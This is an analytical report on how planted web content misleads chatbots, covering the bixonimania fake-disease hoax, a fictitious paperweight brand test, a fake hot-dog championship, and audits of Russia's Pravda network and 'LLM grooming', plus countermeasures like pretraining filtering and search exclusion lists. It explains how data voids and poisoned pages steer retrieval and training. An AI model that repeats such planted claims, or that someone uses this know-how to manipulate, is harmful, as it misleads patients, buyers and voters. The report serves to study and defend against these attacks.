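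The journal's editor retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), mentions three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says the authors disagree with the decision. Preprints.org withdrew the second fake paper on 10 April, after 23 months online. The withdrawal notice, *Withdrawn*, filed under Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

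Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but she has not published a comparison of their answers from before and after November 2024.

### A company that sold $8,251 paperweights

Businesses also have reason to care about this weakness. In late 2025, Mateusz Makosiewicz of the marketing software company Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight brand called Xarumei and built a website for it. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes putting 56 questions to eight AI products. Many of the questions, such as which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights, contained a false premise.

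Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ to the company's website and published three false accounts elsewhere: a glossy blog post, a supposed insider's story on Reddit, and an "investigation" on Medium. The three accounts contradicted the FAQ and one another. The Medium post debunked some of the other false claims before introducing its own, including an invented founder and a warehouse in Portland. He then asked the same 56 questions again.

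| Product | With only the company's website | After the false accounts appeared |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 53 or 54 of 56 correct | Repeated planted claims in under 7% of answers; cited the official list in 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often doubted that the brand existed | Repeated planted claims in 37–39% of answers |
| Google's AI Mode | Often doubted that the brand existed | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
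| Perplexity | Wrong on about 40%; confused the brand with Xiaomi | Repeated planted claims in 37–39% of answers |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Repeated planted claims as fact |
| Microsoft Copilot | Did well on neutral questions, badly on leading ones | Blended all three stories |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said the brand did not exist | Said the brand did not exist |

With 56 questions, 37–39% is about 21 or 22 answers, and 7% is about four. The gap between ChatGPT and the weaker products is too large to dismiss as chance. But Makosiewicz graded the answers himself, and he added the official list and the false accounts at the same time. The test therefore can't show whether the list helped ChatGPT resist the false accounts, or how the other products would have done without it.

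Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal objected that the research was not about truth and lies. He has a point, because Xarumei has no real founder or sales figures, and the "official" answers were as fictional as the rest. The official answers were also mostly refusals to give information, while the false accounts included names and numbers. The test measured whether a chatbot prefers a company's own statements to a detailed account by someone else. With a real company, a chatbot is sometimes right to prefer the outside account, since a firm hiding a defect may well deny it on its website.

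Makosiewicz concludes that brands should publish detailed official information and monitor what chatbots say about them. The article recommends a tool that Ahrefs sells for this monitoring. The company therefore has an interest in making the problem look serious, though this doesn't invalidate the answers he collected.

### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tried an even simpler test in February 2026. He posted one article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited an invented South Dakota championship. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and Google Search's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

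Germain told the story in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had no product to sell, though he chose a silly subject partly to draw attention to his reporting. He doesn't report a number of questions or a success rate, so his account shows that one page can be enough, but not how often. During the interview, the presenter searched for the best traffic police officers at hula-hooping, another topic Germain had invented, and Google's AI Overview described two of his fictional officers.

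Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider soon tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named him. He suspects his claim had more support by then because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, though the BBC article said it was false.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

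### Why invented subjects are the easiest targets

In April 2024, a search for bixonimania found only what its inventors had written. A search for conjunctivitis finds thousands of pages by doctors and hospitals, so four false ones would probably not appear among the first results. A topic with few reliable pages is called a data void, and inventing a name creates one immediately. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain had almost no competition.

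These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would repeat a lie about a well-known subject. Notopoulos's failure suggests that even a few existing pages can affect whether a chatbot repeats a planted lie, although those pages supported another falsehood.

An invented subject also has a disadvantage for an attacker, because nobody asks about it. Planted text reaches people only if it answers a question they already have. Text about bixonimania could do this when people ask about its symptoms. Text about a small company's product, a local lawyer or a new supplement could do it more easily, because customers ask for recommendations and there may be few independent pages.

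### Trained on it or just looked it up

The dates show that the first answers in both Osmanovic Thunström's experiment and the hot-dog test came from retrieval rather than training. However, Osmanovic Thunström had planned her experiment around Common Crawl's role in training, and Schneier (2026) titled a post about the hot-dog test *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO* dates Perplexity's answer about prevalence to 27 April 2024, one day after the first preprint gave the figure of one in 90,000. The number might instead have come from a March blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" Even that post was only six weeks old, too recent for Perplexity's model to have learned the figure in training. The hot-dog claim took a day to appear in chatbot answers.

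In the paperweight test, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers at first expressed doubt that Xarumei existed. After Makosiewicz published the false accounts, they confidently described its founder and warehouse. He had asked the same model the same questions, so its answers probably changed because its search results had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used the planted pages, apparently because it had no access to them. That limit protected it from the false accounts, but it would also have kept it from telling a customer anything about a genuine new company.

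Later answers about bixonimania are harder to explain. The preprints stayed online until 2026, so a model trained on web text from late 2024 could have learned about the disease in training and also found it through search. Even with search off, a wrong answer would not show that the model had learned about the disease in training, because models often invent information about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species of microbe, with no planted text involved, and explicitly allowed them to answer that a species was unknown. The models still assigned the species to a category in 33.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

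A convincing test would look for a detail a model is unlikely to guess, such as the figure of one in 90,000 or the name of Xarumei's founder. The tester would ask for it many times with search off, without giving away the answer in the question. They would also question an older model whose training data ended before the hoax, and ask about other invented names that nobody had published. If only the newer model gave the planted detail, and did so repeatedly, it would almost certainly have learned it in training.

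Olmo 3 would be a good candidate for this test because its web data ended in December 2024, after both preprints appeared but before *Nature* exposed them, and a researcher could search that data for the fake papers. GPT-6 Astra would be a worse candidate because its training data probably includes reports exposing the hoax as well as the fake papers themselves.

Citations are the weakest of these clues. Germain notes that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information in the answer, and a missing link doesn't prove that the answer came from training.

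No one seems to have documented a deployed chatbot that, with search off, repeated a false claim planted to deceive it. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most people test chatbots with search on, as ordinary users do, and a successful attacker would have no reason to announce it. Still, bixonimania began with two blog posts and two preprints, whereas the models that Slocum and colleagues tested usually needed thousands of documents to form a firm belief. A model may need fewer to memorize a name.

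### Patients, buyers and businesses

More than 230 million people ask health questions every week, according to OpenAI figures reported by La Nación. Bixonimania was a fairly harmless disease to plant, and Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit the risk. But according to the first preprint, doctors often confuse it with conjunctivitis, and most people recover after two weeks with blue-light glasses. Someone who believed this could leave a contagious infection untreated and buy glasses they didn't need.

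*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, reports that some chatbots advised people to see an ophthalmologist, which would probably have led to the right diagnosis. According to its headline, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but Osmanovic Thunström describes individual conversations rather than a count of users, and no patient is known to have come to harm. The article also notes that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. That ranking covers chatbots in general, not just problems caused by planted text.

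Companies' self-promotion already reaches buyers through chatbots. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first. He also found a chatbot drawing on a fake study that a company had published about its medical product, and others repeating promotional material as financial advice. A reader who saw such a ranking on the company's website would know who wrote it, but in a chatbot's answer the company's authorship may be apparent only from a link that few people open.

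False claims can also damage a business. In the invented Reddit story, a pricing error at Xarumei cut the price of a $36,000 paperweight to $199, and several chatbots repeated the claim. A former employee or a competitor could publish something similar about a real shop, and its owner might never see the conversations in which customers read it. Germain suggests that AI companies could be legally responsible for such answers. Section 230, an American law, generally protects them from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's reply is the company's own product.

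Fictional material also reaches chatbots outside these tests. ProPublica investigated Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a registered company whose website appears to be entirely fiction, including its history and job advertisements. When the reporter searched for an industry award mentioned on the site, Google's AI Overview named the company as a notable recent winner. A potential customer checking the company's claims would have found what looked like independent confirmation but probably came from the company itself.

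### Errors that return as sources

When someone publishes a chatbot's mistake, other chatbots can find and cite it. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, describes how the search consultant Lily Ray asked Perplexity for industry news and received a report of a Google update that never happened. Perplexity cited two AI-written articles on other agencies' blogs. This happened without a planned attack, and each new article that repeats the error makes it look better supported.

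The *Cureus* paper did the same for bixonimania, with more authority than a blog. It is not known whether its citation of the fake preprint came from a chatbot, a search engine or another paper's references. For 16 months, anyone checking the disease could find a peer-reviewed article that described it as real. Retracting the article does not remove that description from copies that crawlers have already made.

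Corrections also reach chatbots through text on the public web. On 25 February 2026, a commenter on Schneier's post asked Grok about the hot-dog championship. Grok still called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion, but explained that he had published a deliberately fake article to show how easily chatbots repeat such claims. Grok could explain this because the BBC had covered the hoax. Most false product claims will never be corrected so prominently.

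## The Pravda news network and what chatbots repeat

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year, whereas Germain needed only one to make chatbots call him a hot-dog champion. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation.

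The Pravda network started in April 2022. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* describes 150 domains that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. By November 2025, the network had grown to 182 domains and 74 countries, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

The figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, comes from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. According to Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, counted about 6,000 a day that year, or 2.2 million in total, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. Both groups' counts include a great many copies.

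Almost all of the sites' content comes from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Software translates each article and posts it to dozens of sister sites, each aimed at a country, an international organisation such as NATO, or speakers of a particular language.

### Evidence of intent

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project suggested that the network's real audience might be language models. Its researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. Mind Matters quotes their definition, which covers mass-producing false narratives "with the intent of manipulating LLM outputs". Because this definition requires intent, a huge number of articles is not enough to show grooming.

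The group's main evidence is that the sites are unpleasant to use. They have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, according to an account of the research in Resilience Media. A publisher who wanted human readers would presumably fix these problems, but they wouldn't hinder a crawler.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, points to a January 2025 talk to Russian officials about pushing Russian narratives to influence AI. The speaker was John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow. The talk shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow by then, but not why the network began almost three years earlier.

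The Pravda network's founders are unlikely to have created it to influence chatbots, because it began seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although they could have adopted that aim later. It also began just after the European Union blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and copying their articles to new addresses is an obvious way around a block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites, which could bring in material from outlets that Wikipedia's editors would recognise if they were cited directly.

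The sites may also be clumsy simply because they were built cheaply. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a contractor who has to show results could point to a large article count. It is plausible that someone built the network for language models, but the evidence is circumstantial.

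### A third of answers, or one in twenty

In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave no clear verdict in 18.2% (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*). Some press coverage went well beyond these findings. Axios's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described the network's 3.6 million articles as "finding their way into leading Western chatbots", but NewsGuard's audit tested only answers about selected claims.

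Alyukov and colleagues, who ran their own tests from Manchester and Bern, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules. They also say that NewsGuard chose obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and that it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that warned about it. NewsGuard's breakdown has a separate category for debunking, so the last criticism must be about which answers belonged there, which nobody can check without the scoring rules.

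The wording of the questions probably raised NewsGuard's figure. According to *Haversack of RAG*, a flyingpenguin blog post about a later audit, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper *NZZ* that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to be counted as repeating it. Chatbots often accept a false premise, as several did when Makosiewicz asked about his invented paperweights.

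For their own audit, on 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked every question in English, in four separate sessions in each city:

4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 sessions × 13 questions = 416 answers

Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim, and 34, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site. The links appeared only with certain kinds of question:

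| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The researchers attribute this to data voids. A search for a well-known claim about the war returns plenty of good journalism, but when only Pravda sites have published a detail, such as a particular story about a biological laboratory in Armenia, the search returns those sites. The researchers argue that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its links should have appeared in response to all kinds of questions.

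Citing the network and repeating its claims were largely separate problems. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, or 13.5% of its 104 answers, while almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four of the false answers used a Pravda link as support, and the other 17 did not link to the network at all. Those 17 may have come from other websites, from training, or from a chatbot's tendency to agree. The researchers doubt that the chatbots made them up, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions and none invented a web address.

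Most of the 30 other answers with Pravda links treated the claims cautiously. But about a third presented the network as one side among conflicting reports, and only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

The study is good evidence that people rarely meet Pravda links unless they ask about something obscure. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. An attacker who understood search engines would target topics that nobody else covers, and could create one by inventing a story. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies everything, including stories that Western media cover thoroughly, whereas an attacker exploiting data voids would be more selective. This is reasonable, but copying everything also fills many data voids without anyone having to look for them. The study also used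 only 13 questions, so a slightly different selection could have changed the percentages substantially.

### Three larger audits in 2026

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published an audit of a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021 as a fake human rights organisation, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

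In 16.6% of the 3,000 answers, the model endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the meat story. Another 30.9% of the answers discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a retired model that was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral, a French AI company, also said the test had used its raw model rather than its finished assistant. The audit therefore shows less about what ordinary users see, although companies build their own products on the developer versions.

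Demos also looked for signs that the foundation had designed its pages for chatbots. In *AI Manipulation*, a summary of the report, co-author Miller (2026) says that 98% of the pages they checked gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. flyingpenguin points out that a standard WordPress plugin adds this permission automatically, and that it also appears on Demos's own page about the report. The setting is therefore poor evidence of intent. Miller also cites as evidence 437 different links to the foundation's material across a group of mutually supporting sites, which could make a single source look like many.

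For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit company, deliberately looked for data voids by collecting claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Its researchers then questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with web search available. Each model gave 128 answers, and 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated a contested or false claim. Many of these answers also included a warning about the claim.

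By far the largest of these studies came out in November from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which is accredited by NATO but outside its command structure. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

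The Pravda network supplied just 1% of those hostile citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. The share did not rise as the election approached, which suggests to the researchers that the citations resulted mainly from how the assistants normally choose sources rather than from a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state.

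### Why the figures differ so much

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Claims spread by Pravda sites | Answers that repeat the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims spread by Pravda sites | Answers that support the claim | 5% |
| Demos | Claims from a sanctioned foundation | Answers that endorse the claim or treat it as legitimate | 16.6% |
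| Global Disinformation Index | Claims that mainstream media barely cover | Answers that repeat the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | An election | Answers that cite a hostile-state source | 4.0–34.6% |

None of these percentages estimates how often an ordinary user gets propaganda from a chatbot. Estimating that would require a sample of the questions people actually ask, which only the AI companies have. An auditor who asks only about obscure Russian claims will get a higher percentage than one who also asks about famous, thoroughly debunked claims.

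The definition of repeating a claim matters just as much. The Global Disinformation Index's figures make it possible to apply several definitions to the same answers. Of the Claude answers that repeated a claim, 60% flagged or contradicted it and 28% presented it as true. For Mistral, the shares were 20% and 48%. Multiplying these by the share of answers that repeated a claim gives:

| Definition | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
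|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim in any way | 70% | 71% |
| Repeats it without flagging or contradicting it | 28% | 57% |
| Presents it as true | 20% | 34% |

The two models are equally bad under the broadest definition, but Mistral is twice as bad as Claude under the middle one. A headline of 70% would be accurate, but it would include answers in which the model reported a claim, named its source and said that nobody had confirmed it, as a careful journalist would.

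Counting links instead of claims also produces different results, because an answer can cite RT for a correct election date or repeat an RT story without citing anything. Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, so the researchers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used.

In the Latvian study, the share of answers citing hostile-state sources was nearly nine times as high in Russian as in Latvian. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election found such sources in 20.9% of Russian-language answers, so the effect of language is not confined to Latvia. In September, researchers for Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. They caution that a model may not have read or used every result.

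An earlier audit by ISD found only a marginal effect of language, but it did not include Russian. ISD tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian in 2025, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. The test used 300 questions, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. According to Riddle, the topic mattered more than the language, and questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin sources much more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. Questions biased in Russia's favour also produced more of these citations.

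The Latvian results complicate the explanation based on data voids. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links only on obscure topics, whereas Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often on well-documented ones. The findings concern different sources. A little-known Pravda site is likely to rank highly only when it has no competition. TASS, a Russian state news agency, covers every major event and is one of the largest Russian-language publishers. A chatbot can therefore cite state media in Russian even when plenty of independent reporting exists.

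Latvian, a language with about two million speakers, had the lowest share. Graf and colleagues warned that languages with little text may be easier to flood, but apparently nobody had flooded Latvian effectively.

Results also vary by chatbot, but small tests provide little evidence about the differences. For Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists put four questions to each of five free chatbots and found Kremlin-linked sources in answers from four of them. They rated Gemini the cleanest, although it had given the most false answers in the Manchester and Bern audit. In 2026, NewsGuard found that Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, relayed Russian, Chinese or Iranian disinformation more than half the time, according to the OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026).

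### Did Russia take control of Volnoye?

One of the Global Disinformation Index's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. The Russian defence ministry announced in July 2026 that it had, and state media repeated the announcement. The Index says Russia never captured the village, which is why no mainstream outlet reported that it had.

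Mistral answered this question eight times, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to a denial:

- In some answers, it stated as fact that Russia had taken the village.
- In others, it attributed the claim to the Russian ministry without saying whether to believe it.
- It also gave the claim with a warning that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains.
- At least once, it said there was no evidence that Russia controlled Volnoye.

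Claude gave the ministry's claim and named the Russian sources. It added that every report it found came from Russian state media, and that it found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors.

Someone with relatives in the village might use the answer to decide whether their family can still get out, or whether a phone call could put them in danger. They would know to look for another source after Claude's answer, but not after Mistral's worst one. Most people ask a question only once, so they wouldn't see that the next answer might contradict the first. According to the Index, 60% of searches end without a click on any result, which suggests that few readers would open the sources either.

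A single error about a village would matter little to most people, but a ministry can announce the capture of a new village every few days. Independent monitors need time to check each claim. Until they do, the topic remains a data void, and a chatbot can find only the ministry's version.

### Repeating a claim is not evidence of poisoned training

Almost everything in these audits concerns retrieval, so they don't show that Russia has poisoned any model's training data. The Volnoye claim was only weeks old when the models repeated it, so they must have found it by searching. Links to Pravda or RT show only what a search returned.

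Miller says that his report is about manipulating what chatbots retrieve, and that this works "without touching the model at all". flyingpenguin objects that Demos never ruled out the possibility that the models remembered the foundation's claims from training. The objection is fair for answers without a link. Asking the same questions with search turned off would have helped to distinguish retrieval from memory.

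Some tests run without search found political differences that can be explained without poisoning. In two of three rounds of the September tests for Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus correctly answered in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but answered in English and Romanian that it had not.

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) questioned four open models, without retrieval, about ten contested narratives concerning Ukraine. The models were Google's Gemma 3 and three versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When questioned in Russian, a version made for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the version made for Russian users rejected it most strongly. With so few models this may not be a general pattern, but it shows that a model's national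 origin is a poor guide to its answers. The researchers found that the mix of training text, its languages and the question format mattered more.

The network's articles could still have some effect through training. Its output for 2024 is small next to a large training dataset:

3.6 million ÷ 9.67 billion pages in Olmo 3's web pool ≈ 0.04%

This assumes that every article is in English and passes every filter, which is far from true. But the network's share of the whole dataset matters less than its share of the text about a particular claim. If it published a few thousand articles about a claim that nobody else mentioned, a model's training data might contain little else on the subject. Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to plant a firm belief, though they trained on them in a concentrated final round.

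Copying articles helps the network little at this stage, because deduplication removes most copies in the same language. Translations count as different documents, but each mainly adds to the text in its own language. False claims may enter training more effectively through Wikipedia, because developers trust it as a source.

### Removing propaganda before training

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, filtered out Russian propaganda before training TildeOpen, its 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, and explained how it did so. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) write in *TildeOpen LLM* that they did this because Russian state-controlled media pollute the public web with falsehoods, which language models then learn.

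They first removed every page from domains on official blocklists, including the one from Latvia's broadcasting regulator, which restricts access to sites that spread propaganda. They still found Russian text with strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian content in the remaining pages, as one would expect if propaganda spreads through copies, forums and small sites that no regulator has listed.

The researchers sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. A document with "tank", "front" and "brigade" would probably fall into a group about war. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

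The method is easy to apply to billions of words, but it removes text by topic, whether or not the text is true. It deletes an independent Russian journalist's report on the war along with a state broadcaster's, and a support group's advice for gay teenagers along with attacks on them. The model then has less Russian text of any kind on the subjects where propaganda is most common, though it may make up some of the loss from text in other languages.

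Nobody yet knows how well the filtering worked. Bergmanis and colleagues tested TildeOpen on grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, but not on resistance to propaganda. Comparing it with a second model trained on the unfiltered text would show the filtering's effect, but training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million GPU hours, so comparing two smaller models would be more realistic.

A simpler rule in the same pipeline may filter out much of the Pravda network. Tilde's researchers also removed sources with more than four subdomains, the prefixes that divide one web address into several sites, because such sources are usually spam. At least some Pravda sites are subdomains of a single address, with separate prefixes for the United States and NATO, so the rule would probably remove them without anyone having to judge their politics.

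If someone connects TildeOpen to a search engine, however, it can still read the propaganda sites that its developers removed.

### Exclusion lists for search

An exclusion list names sites for a chatbot's search system to ignore. The Global Disinformation Index tested a list of 191 sites on Claude by comparing 34 pairs of answers, one in each pair with the list and one without. Thirty of the 34 answers without the list drew search results from those sites, compared with one of the answers with it.

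The list made no measurable difference to whether Claude agreed with the claims. It agreed in ten of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. The typical chance difference between two groups of this size is:

√(2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 34) ≈ 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points

The difference was about nine points, so the test could not have detected a modest improvement. It does suggest that the list did not fully solve the problem, since many answers still agreed with the claim even with almost all the listed sources removed.

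Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes NewsGuard's warning that the network keeps adding domains, so a blocklist that is complete today may be out of date tomorrow. Blocking every Pravda site would also leave the Russian outlets and influencers that supply its articles, and everyone else who repeats them. A blocklist could remove the page that attributes a claim to the Russian defence ministry while leaving a blog that repeats the claim without a source.

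AI companies can block sources. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, asked chatbots for material from RT and Sputnik in June and August 2026. Most supplied it, though Gemini and Mistral's assistant did so only after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused. The organisation argues that Meta AI's refusal shows the other companies could comply with EU sanctions too. However, a request for a particular outlet's articles, as in these tests, is much easier to recognise than a question whose answer happens to rely on that outlet.

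The harder problem is deciding which sources to put on a blocklist. A company can block RT in the European Union by following a published legal decision. No such decision covers a small website that often agrees with the Kremlin, or a Western commentator who quotes Russian officials. Somebody has to judge whether each source is part of a state campaign or merely expresses an unpopular opinion, and the user will not see that judgement in the answer. A government could also use a blocklist to remove its critics by declaring them foreign agents.

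Excluding a source can also make answers worse. Someone who asks what Russia says about Volnoye needs the ministry's statement, and TASS is the natural place to look. The Global Disinformation Index accepts that a chatbot may use state media, even sanctioned outlets, if it names them and puts their claims in context. Claude's answer about Volnoye did this without a list. Labelling a citation "Russian state media" would require less political judgement than removing the source, at least where the state openly owns it. Someone would still have to identify covert sites such as Pravda's, but they accounted for only one in a hundred hostile citations in the Latvian study.

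Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the gaps in reliable coverage. They suggest that search engines warn users, and the chatbots that rely on them, when a query has few reliable results, and work with news organisations to cover such topics before propagandists do. The warning would cover the quality of the results as a whole, so nobody would have to judge each site's politics. But reporting from a village near the front line is slow and dangerous, and a ministry can announce the village's capture before journalists can report on it.
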